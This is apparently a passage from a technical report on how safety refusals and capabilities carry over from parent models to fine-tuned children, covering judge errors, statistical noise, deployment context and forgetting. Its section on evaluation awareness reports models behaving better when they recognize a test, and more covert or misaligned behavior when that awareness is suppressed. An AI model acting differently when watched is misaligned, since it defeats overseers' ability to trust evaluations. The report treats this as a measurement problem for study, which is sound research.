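Task accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, can depend on answer format as well as skill. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used text patterns to find the final answer in each response. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 19% on science questions that mostly had four options and 42% on yes/no questions. Both scores are worse than guessing, so the model was probably giving many answers in a form that the patterns missed. After fine-tuning, it scored 69% and 87%, but some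 of that gain probably came from formatting rather than knowledge.

### Four models, two judges

The same study shows how much the choice of safety measure matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on five harmless datasets. These were Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K (school math), ARC (multiple-choice science), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning) and BoolQ (yes/no reading questions). They trained each model on each dataset with four low-rank adapter settings, which combined a rank of 16 or 64 with a narrow or wide set of layers. This made 80 runs, each lasting five epochs, or passes through the data.

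They then gave the models 1,840 dangerous prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether each answer was harmful. A second classifier, from the SORRY-Bench safety test and trained on 2,640 hand-labeled examples, judged whether the answer complied with the request.

The models trained on ARC and BoolQ had learned to answer in one letter or word, and many did so on the safety questions too. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked many such answers as unsafe, even though they could not help anyone do harm. The table gives the harmful-response rates, according to Llama Guard, for each parent and its most accurate child on two of the datasets.

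| Model | Parent | Child, math (GSM8K) | Child, multiple choice (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

The parent–offspring slope from these figures is 0.04 for the math children and 1.5 for the multiple-choice children. Four parents are far too few for a real estimate, and Qwen3-4B has a large influence on both slopes. Much of the multiple-choice slope may also come from Llama Guard misreading single letters. An analyst who trusted its labels would conclude that harmfulness is barely heritable under the math dataset and strongly heritable under the multiple-choice one.

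The two judges also disagreed about coherent answers. For models trained on Alpaca, where one-letter answers were not a problem, compliance rates were generally higher than harmful-response rates, so some answers complied without being harmful. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

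Harmfulness also varied with the length of training. It generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as their parents on average, and Qwen3-4B, which started with the highest rate of harmfulness, was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered. Accuracy was generally highest at the last epoch, so developers would probably use that version, and a study that tested only the first epoch would overstate how much safety they lose.

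Even the choice of prompts could reverse the result. After math training, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than its parent on SORRY-Bench's prompts but more harmful on a set of 500 prompts with clearly harmful intent.

The study also illustrates why safety and capability need to be measured together. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter after training to preserve safety, cut the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.2-1B on Science10k from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. With Qwen3-4B on math, both safety and accuracy improved. The measurement problems probably also apply to larger models and full fine-tuning, but the effects may differ in size, since all four models are small and all the fine-tuning used adapters.

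### Judges that drift between parent and child

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the effect on a measured rate, which for harmful answers is

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

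If the judge is equally accurate on parents and children, it multiplies every difference by the same J. This shrinks the mean shift but doesn't change the slope. If J differs between parents and children, the slope is multiplied by the ratio of the children's J to the parents'. For example, if J is 0.9 for parents and 0.6 for children, a true slope of 0.9 appears as 0.6.

Drift can also make a child model appear less safe than its parent when it is not. Suppose both models answer 10% of dangerous requests harmfully, and the judge correctly flags 95% of those answers. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the parent's harmless answers but 20% of the child's, because many of the child's are incoherent, the measured rate of harmful answers is 10.4% for the parent and 27.5% for the child.

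Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J.

This requires people to label a sample of answers by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a measured rate of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than ten points wide. A correction based only on the parents' answers may not work for the children, because a judge's accuracy can vary between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading one model's biology answers and 0.38 when grading another's. In that study's worst case, applying the same correction to two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

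Fiedler's examples involve correctness rather than safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also examined correctness, and found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges could therefore overstate the capabilities of a child model that fine-tuning has weakened.

Fine-tuning can change the kind of text a judge grades. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model that reasons before it answers. The parent usually finished its reasoning and then answered, while the children trained on general instructions almost stopped reasoning. The judges were comparing the end of a chain of reasoning with a direct reply, so Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main results.

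Agreement between judges is somewhat reassuring, but the raw percentage can mislead when nearly every answer gets the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges graded answers in English and in translation. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges were more consistent on overt harms such as violence.

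### How noise creates a false gap

Even with a perfect judge, a measured rate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 prompts and a rate near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points and the sampling variance is 0.0025.

Noise in the children's scores scatters the points around the fitted line but doesn't tilt it on average. Only noise in the parents' scores biases the slope toward zero, because some of the parents that seem safest were just lucky. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, explains that the measured slope equals the true slope times the reliability, which is

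reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

Suppose refusals and a capability are equally heritable, with a true slope of 0.9, and the parents' true scores on each have a standard deviation of ten points. The two tests differ only in size.

| | Refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 | 2,500 |
| True variance between parents | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sampling variance | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
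| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| True slope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Measured slope | 0.72 | 0.89 |

A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the capability is more heritable. Capability benchmarks are often larger than safety tests, so this error would tend to make capabilities seem to outlast safeguards.

Dividing the measured slope by the reliability corrects it, giving 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. An analyst can estimate the reliability by testing the parents twice and checking how well the scores agree. Berglund notes that retesting only the 20–30% of subjects with the most extreme scores is often nearly as good as retesting everyone.

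The correction adds uncertainty when the retest is small. In Berglund's medical example, retesting 2% of patients moved the slope from −0.43 to −0.57 but increased the width of the confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.42. Testing whether a slope is zero doesn't require the correction, because noise shrinks a slope without changing its sign.

A more serious problem is that the correction assumes unrelated errors in the parents' and children's scores. If both take the same 100 prompts, a parent that happens to do well on those particular prompts may pass that quirk to its child. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and are equally large in parents and children. The measured slope is then (0.009 + 0.00125)/0.0125 = 0.82, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 1.03, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Running the same prompts again doesn't reveal this problem, because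 the second run has the same quirks. A better design splits the prompts at random into halves A and B and calculates

slope = Cov(child on B, parent on A) / Cov(parent on B, parent on A).

The parent's luck on half A then has no systematic connection to either score on half B.

Tests with the same number of items can also differ in reliability. If parents' true scores have a standard deviation of ten points around 50%, a reliability of 0.95 requires 475 independent items. If the standard deviation is five points, it requires 1,900. Related items add less information than independent ones, as do children of the same parent. Miller gives the example of a math test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, whose 2,500 items provided only as much information as about 700 independent ones.

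*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence that spread and noise have to be considered together. It examined which capability benchmarks let developers predict the ranking of larger models from smaller ones. Neither the spread of scores between models nor the noise during training was a good predictor alone, but the ratio of spread to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with successful prediction.

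### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

A common problem in measuring refusals is that the parent models barely differ. In Cao and colleagues' study, seven of the eight parents complied with 7.3% or fewer of the harmful requests, while Ministral-8B complied with 24.3%, so a slope fitted to all eight would depend mostly on Ministral-8B. Harder prompts, such as disguised dangerous requests, could produce larger differences between parents, but refusing a disguised request is a somewhat different trait from refusing a plain one.

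Ceilings also make percentage points misleading. Suppose one parent refuses 99% of dangerous requests and another refuses 90%, and fine-tuning divides the odds of refusal by nine in both cases. The first child's odds fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so it refuses 92%. The second's fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so it refuses 50%. The losses are 7 and 40 points, and the slope of child on parent is 4.6 when measured in points. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), both children lose the same amount and the slope is 1.

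The better scale depends on the purpose. A change in percentage points is proportional to the change in the number of harmful answers, which is what matters to the people a model might harm. Log-odds are better for comparing a safeguard near its ceiling with a capability in the middle of its range. A study should report both if the choice of scale changes which trait appears more heritable.

Log-odds are infinite for a model that refuses 100 out of 100 requests, and estimates near the ceiling are very noisy. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at a refusal rate of 50% and 1.0 at 99%. Generalized linear mixed models avoid some of this trouble by using individual answers instead of each AI model's overall rate. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey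 and colleagues (2026) recommend these models, which can also estimate each question's difficulty.

### A minimum protocol

A study that compares the heritability of a safeguard and a capability should do at least the following:

- **Measure both traits with equal precision.** The number of prompts should give the parents' scores the same reliability on both traits, for instance 0.95, and the study should publish that figure with the raw and corrected slopes. Parents and children need the same system prompt and sampling settings.
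- **Check coherence before safety.** Incoherent answers should have their own category, neither safe nor unsafe, and the study should report how common they are in each model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a separate language model finds the text.
- **Use two judges from different model families, and check both against human labels.** The labels should cover parents and children separately. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) flags a panel of judges when their average chance-corrected agreement on 200 items is below 0.6, but it tests correctness separately, because judges can agree and be wrong.
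- **Train several children per parent with different random seeds, and decide in advance when training stops.** In Cao and colleagues' study, three children that differed only in their seed had harmful compliance rates that were typically 5 points apart and in one case 26.

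## Separating a model's dispositions from its deployment context

Researchers often test a parent model through its developer's service, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and safety filters. They may then download a child model and run it with neither. If the child refuses fewer dangerous requests, fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals, or the child may only lack the prompt and filters. The prompt and filters are part of the deployment context, which is everything around the weights that shapes behavior, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's) and the sampling settings. Copying the weights does not copy this context, so a child can seem to have lost a safety trait when only the context has changed.

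### How much of a refusal comes from the weights

On some topics, most refusals come from the provider's filters rather than from the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be toxic. It counted refusals by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

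These figures don't show how often GPT-5.5 would refuse without the filter, because the blocked tasks never reached the model. The rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it would have accepted all of them, to 44%, if it would have refused them all. A child without filters that refused 10% of the same tasks could therefore be more cautious than its parent's weights or much less cautious. In either case, comparing it with the hosted total of 44% would make it seem to have lost most of its parent's refusals.

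The size of this problem depends on the subject and the kind of model. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize harmful jokes, reports that providers blocked well under 1% of its samples. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, found robust filters in the commercial models it tested but no working filters in the open ones. Comparing a child model with its parent is therefore riskiest when the child is an open model distilled from a commercial one.

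A hosted service may even hand a request to a different model, which is called fallback routing. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, encountered this. It attributes the results to the whole route and labels them with the share of requests that involved the fallback model.

Developers also offer the same weights in more than one context. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the 5.1 versions differ only in the classifiers added to Fable. A tester who mistook Mythos for a derivative of Fable could find a loss of refusals even though the two models have identical weights.

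### Crossing models with contexts

Animal breeders face the same difficulty when they compare stocks from different farms. Their solution is to raise both stocks on one farm, so that feed and weather can't explain the differences that remain. For models, the equivalent is a crossed design, which tests the parent and the child in the same set of contexts. The score of model i in context j is then

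score = μ + wᵢ + cⱼ + (wc)ᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall mean, wᵢ is how far model i's average over all contexts lies from μ, and cⱼ is how far context j's average over all models lies from μ. The interaction (wc)ᵢⱼ is the remainder, which captures how differently the models respond to the same change of context. In this sense, a model's disposition is its whole pattern of behavior across contexts rather than one score.

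Suppose a parent and its child refuse dangerous requests at these rates:

| | With the default prompt | Without it | Loss from removing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Child | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Loss from parent to child | 5 points | 40 points | |

A tester who runs the parent with the prompt and the child without it finds a 50-point loss. When both models are tested the same way, the loss is 5 points with the prompt and 40 without it. Running the parent without the prompt and the child with it makes the child look 5 points safer than its parent.

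Averaged over both contexts, the parent's refusal rate is 22.5 percentage points higher than the child's. Averaged over both models, the prompt raises the refusal rate by 27.5 points. These effects add up to the 50-point gap in the mismatched comparison, so attributing that gap to fine-tuning wrongly includes the whole effect of the prompt. The mismatched comparison also can't show the interaction between fine-tuning and the prompt. Removing the prompt lowers the child's refusal rate by 35 points more than the parent's, so fine-tuning has made the child's refusals depend more on the prompt. The ceiling at 100% doesn't explain this, because removing the prompt divides the parent's odds of refusal by 2.25 and the child's by 8.5.

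The relevant matched figure depends on how people will use the child. The 5-point loss matters most if a company always serves the model with the default prompt, but if a developer publishes the weights, the 40-point loss matters because anyone who downloads them can delete the prompt.

Mismatched contexts can distort the parent–offspring slope as well as the average. If the prompt adds the same number of points to every parent's refusal rate, the slope doesn't change. But suppose the prompt halves the share of requests that each parent fails to refuse, raising refusal rates of 55–95% to 77.5–97.5%. If fine-tuning lowers every rate measured without the prompt by 20 points, the true slope is 1. Regressing children measured without the prompt on parents measured with it gives a slope of 2, because the prompt has halved the differences between parents.

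With open weights, an experimenter can run both models with the same prompt and filter. An outsider usually can't switch off a commercial provider's filter, so the best alternative is to count the filter's blocks separately and report a range, such as the 4 to 44% for GPT-5.5.

### Prompt templates

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early crossed experiment on models that are now old, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned the models on school math with several prompt templates, then tested each fine-tuned version with several templates. These included a plain chat template and one that added a safety prompt Meta recommended for Llama 2. The table gives the share of 400 dangerous requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the model's answer the worst possible harmfulness score.

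| | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, safety prompt | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2.75% | 0.00% | 27.25% | 0.75% |
| Child trained with plain template | 11.00% | 1.08% | 22.75% | 4.50% |
| Child trained with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | 36.25% | 27.00% |

The safety prompt made five of the six models less harmful, but it made the Llama child trained with it much more harmful. A tester who assumed that safety prompts always help would have badly misjudged that child. The GPT-3.5 child trained with the plain template was less harmful than its parent under that template but more harmful under the safety prompt, though the differences are small and each figure comes from a single training run.

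Lyu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages safety most on inputs that resemble the training format. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterward.

Capability scores also depended on the template. The Llama parent solved 20.3% of the math problems with the plain template and 6.5% with the safety prompt. The child trained with the plain template solved 33.4% with the plain template and 30.0% with the safety prompt. The child's gain over the parent was thus 13.1 points when both used the plain template and 23.5 points when both used the safety prompt. Comparing the parent under the safety prompt with the child under the plain template would give a gain of 26.9 points.

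The effect of wording also varies by task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama-2-13B refused 74% of harmless requests to judge offensiveness when the instructions allowed it not to answer. Models generally refused less when the instructions demanded an answer, but wording made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

### Ten generations of owls

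In Vo and colleagues' experiment on passing preferences between models through lists of numbers, a trait that survived ten generations almost disappeared when the system prompt changed. Each of the three lineages began with a teacher, a copy of the original Qwen model fine-tuned on 90 examples that praised owls. Every later student learned only from numbers its predecessor generated.

Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt. They then tested the models on 20 prompts that asked them to choose an animal, using both the default system prompt and an empty one. The table shows how often the models mentioned owls, and each figure is based on 180 replies.

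| | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 80% |
| First generation | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% | 0% |

The preference for owls declined more slowly when the models were tested with the default system prompt than with the empty one. With the default prompt, the rate of expression fell by almost half in the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers, and by about 10% of what was left in each of the next nine. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero or level off. With the empty prompt, the preference seemed to almost disappear in one generation, so testing with that prompt alone would be misleading. With a third prompt, which told the model that it was ChatGPT, the tenth generation mentioned owls in only 3 of 180 replies, while the teachers mentioned them in 175.

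Vo and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to find out whether the preference was gone or only unexpressed. They found the direction in which owl training had shifted the teachers' activations from the original model's, and measured how far each student's activations had shifted the same way. For each lineage, they took this direction from the other two lineages' teachers. With the empty prompt, the tenth-generation students' activations had still shifted in this direction on all 20 prompts, about 30% as far as with the default prompt.

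That probe reading is not enough to identify an owl preference, because a decoy direction built only from prompts about dolphins also gave positive readings. Under the default prompt, the probe itself also gave positive readings in a lineage whose students never acquired the preference. Vo and colleagues ran a second, more convincing test, in which they took the average shift between the original model and a tenth-generation student and added it to the original model's activations. Across the three lineages, this made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of replies under the empty prompt, although the students themselves never mentioned owls under that prompt. Shifts from a lineage without owl training did not have this effect.

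According to Vo and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that the students' preference became tied to the prompt they trained under. They cite an earlier experiment that removed the prompt from both training and testing and still found transfer, so matching the training and testing conditions seems to matter more than the prompt itself. This resembles Lyu and colleagues' Llama results, in which each of the two templates was more dangerous for the child trained with it. But a tie to the training prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers also trained only under the default prompt and still mentioned owls 80% of the time without it. Perhaps direct training on owl text instills a preference strong enough to persist when the prompt changes.

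**The decay rates come from three selected lineages, and a randomly chosen teacher might pass on much less.** Vo and colleagues picked two of the lineages for their high yield of usable data, with 97% and 87% of the number sequences passing the filter. They had chosen the third in advance, and 66% of its sequences passed. Across eight teachers made by the same recipe, all of which mentioned owls in every reply, the share ranged from 1.5% to 97%. The teacher with the lowest share produced only 444 usable sequences out of 30,000, and its students did not pick up the preference. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful lineage's data to 444 sequences, the first student's rate fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an earlier set of prompts.

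The experiment is also a poor guide to how quickly refusals would fade, because it tested a preference for owls, which is not a safety trait, and restarted from the original weights at every step, which ordinary chains of fine-tuning don't do.

### Families that share a recipe

Models from one developer can resemble each other because the developer trained them similarly, even if none inherited weights from another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audited 21 open models and concluded that refusal and compliance are stable within model families across generations and sizes. On ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, three generations of small Qwen models refused 3.2, 2.7 and 3.3% of harmless prompts, while three generations of small Llama models refused 6.6, 17.1 and 8.6%.

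The Qwen figures are stable, but the Llama figures vary almost threefold. The audit's statistical test compares only these two families, and the differences between them aren't significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and p = 0.14 for complying harmfully with toxic ones). The F ratio for refusals, 5.73, corresponds to a sibling correlation of 0.61. That would be a strong family resemblance, but two families are far too few to establish it. Harmful compliance on ToxiGen was at most 0.11% in all six models, so the models barely differed on this measure.

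Even a clear family resemblance wouldn't show that a model inherited the trait through its weights. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion weights and Llama-3-8B about eight billion, so the later model isn't just a fine-tuned copy of the earlier one. Meta may have reused training data, guidelines for human raters or its ideas about what a model should refuse. The audit credits post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A shared training recipe can make models similar, as shared soil does for the plants in Bourrat's example.

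The audit also includes two models that were fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on text from its R1 model, while Alibaba used its own methods to turn the same base into a chat model. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, Alibaba's model gave harmful answers to none and DeepSeek's to 15.7%. Alibaba's 7B and 72B chat models, which have different weights but come from the same developer and generation, gave harmful answers to 0.2% and 0%.

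In this case, the resemblance tracks the training recipe rather than the weights. This is only one case, and the audit's two judges often disagreed about whether a model had complied with a harmful request. The audit also ran each model with its own chat template, so the models' contexts differed.

A crossed design can separate weights from recipes too. An experimenter would apply each of several recipes to each of several base models, then check whether the children more closely resemble others with the same base or the same recipe. For models collected from a public platform, an analyst can add a term for the developer to the regression. The regression then estimates the slope only from differences between parents from the same developer, which may be small. The term also removes any differences between developers that children inherited through the weights.

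### Models that recognize a test

Whether a situation looks like a test is part of the context, and it is hard to hold constant. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models dangerous requests in several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Being told that someone was checking therefore does not fully explain why the models complied less often.

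Nayan and colleagues define a "safety validity gap" as the absolute difference in a safety score between two contexts that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. A parent–child study should keep the sign of the difference, because a parent that is ten points safer in tests and a child that is ten points less safe in them would otherwise have the same gap.

A parent and its child may also differ in how often they recognize a test. Suppose both give harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests when they recognize a test and 15% when they don't. If the parent recognizes the test 60% of the time and the child 20%, their measured rates are 9% and 13%. The child looks less safe only because it recognizes the test less often.

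Fine-tuning can change how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best score was 0.71, but it fell to 0.62 on a set of prompts that separated the format of a test from its purpose, so some of the apparent recognition was probably sensitivity to exam-like formatting.

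*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training. In the larger model, the share of replies with at least a weak sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 3.4% after the first stage and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A test-recognition signal in the models' activations barely correlated with what the models wrote, so discarding replies that mention a test is unlikely to remove the problem.

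A model's size may also affect how readily it recognizes tests, which is relevant when a small student learns from a large teacher. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that internal signs of test recognition grew steadily with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. However, Nayan and colleagues found only a weak effect of size on their transcript task.

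There is some evidence that recognizing a test makes more advanced models behave better. Hua writes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more test-aware during post-training, and that suppressing this awareness sometimes increased misaligned responses. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research describes a similar result, in which removing test-aware reasoning increased covert behavior.

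Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Ivanov quotes, also contains a mismatched comparison between models. Suppressing one internal signal of test awareness raised Opus 4.6's rate of misaligned behavior above the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But those two models were tested without the suppression, which might have raised their rates too. Applying it to all three models would show whether Opus 4.6's behavior depends more on recognizing tests than the other two models' behavior does.

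Testers can also make tests more realistic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a simulated coding environment in which models much less often consider that they might be in a test than they do in the tool it was built on. The institute also used the simulation to run tasks taken from its staff's real use of a coding agent, which helps show whether models recognize a test from the task or from the environment.

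Changing the system prompt can also affect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from system prompts eliminated test awareness even in capable models. In a crossed design, a difference between results with and without a system prompt may therefore come partly from the prompt's instructions and partly from a change in test awareness.

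## Capability loss and forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model lose skills as well as safeguards. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to estimate the nutrients in a described meal. One such nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!" When a message had nothing to do with food, the original model pointed this out 99.6% of the time, but the fine-tuned model did so only 10.7% of the time.

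Catastrophic forgetting is a drastic loss of earlier abilities during new training. If ordinary fine-tuning often caused it, that would undermine the claim that capabilities outlast safeguards. Most experiments on forgetting start from only a few parent models, so they measure retention rather than the parent–offspring slope.

### How a new task disturbs old skills

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the error on new examples, but old skills depend on the same weights, and nothing in the basic calculation protects them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work through this in a small network that stores facts. Each subject has a vector k, a weight matrix turns k into an internal state h, and the network reads the answer from h. One training step on a new fact changes the internal state of an old fact by

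Δh_old = −η × (k_old · k_new) × δ_new.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and δ_new is the gradient of the new fact's error, which points in the direction that would increase that error. The dot product measures how similar the two subjects' vectors are. The update for the new fact also changes the old one if the subjects are similar, but leaves it unchanged if the dot product is zero.

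The accumulated weight updates determine how far a fine-tuned model ends up from its parent. A higher learning rate makes each update larger. Updates from varied examples partly cancel, while updates from examples with similar answers add up. Training fewer weights limits how the network can change.

### Learning rate and data

Small differences in training settings can determine whether a child model forgets older abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions. For each task, they tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) and measured the average change in nine older abilities, including two safety behaviors.

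The settings that produced the best chemistry score raised it by 36.8 points but lowered scores on older abilities by 8.5 points. Slightly gentler settings raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered the older scores by only 1.4. A developer who chose settings by chemistry score alone would have lost 7.1 more points of older ability to gain 2.2 more points in chemistry.

The bar exam was harder to learn without forgetting. The best overall trade-off gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 to forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3, so limiting forgetting can mean learning less of the new task. Forgetting is also hard to detect from the new task alone, because neither the training error nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly.

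A lower learning rate can worsen capability loss. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples for one pass through the data. The model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at one learning rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. The model also learned less math at the lower rate. A second pass at that rate raised the instruction-following score only to 41.6%.

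Replay, which mixes older data into the new training data, protects more directly against forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay prevented the forgetting that high learning rates otherwise cause. Developers who control pretraining can also include some of the specialist text at that stage. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pretrained this way needed less adjustment later and forgot less.

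### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the classic comparison of full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. It trained Llama-2-7B on code and math with both methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

After training on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the older abilities. An adapter of rank 256 learned less, solving 22.4% of the problems, but it also forgot less, scoring 61.7% on the older abilities.

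The adapter's advantage over full training depended on the subject. When Biderman and colleagues trained on question-and-answer examples about code, the rank-256 adapter matched full training on programming and forgot less. With math examples, it forgot nearly as much as full training, which offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so weaker learning doesn't fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, though, adapters sometimes forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial losses with ordinary adapters. Penalizing changes from the original model, guided by a sample of older data, preserved about 4 more points.

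### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of models under different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. They fell most sharply for math, where even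 small gains came with large drops on the older benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the child's answers on the new task had moved from the parent's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

KL = Σ p_parent(y) × ln[p_parent(y) / p_child(y)],

where the sum runs over possible answers y. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The table gives invented probabilities for a parent and two possible children.

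| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Child that builds on the parent's habits | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Child trained on examples that favor B | 8% | 90% | 2% | 1.80 |

Both derivative models are right 98% of the time, but the second has moved three times as far from the parent model. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its parent, as in the first case, because it strengthens answers the model already gives.

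A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. The most persuasive test used supervised training on labels chosen to keep the image network as close as possible to its original behavior. This training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm.

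Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. In most of their tests, removing the penalty that keeps a model near its parent made little difference to reinforcement learning. Models also forgot much less during supervised training when they wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers that the original model wrote only once were not enough to produce this reduction.

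The gap between the two methods can be very large. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math questions with each method. The supervised version imitated worked solutions from a larger Qwen model.

| Test | Parent | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
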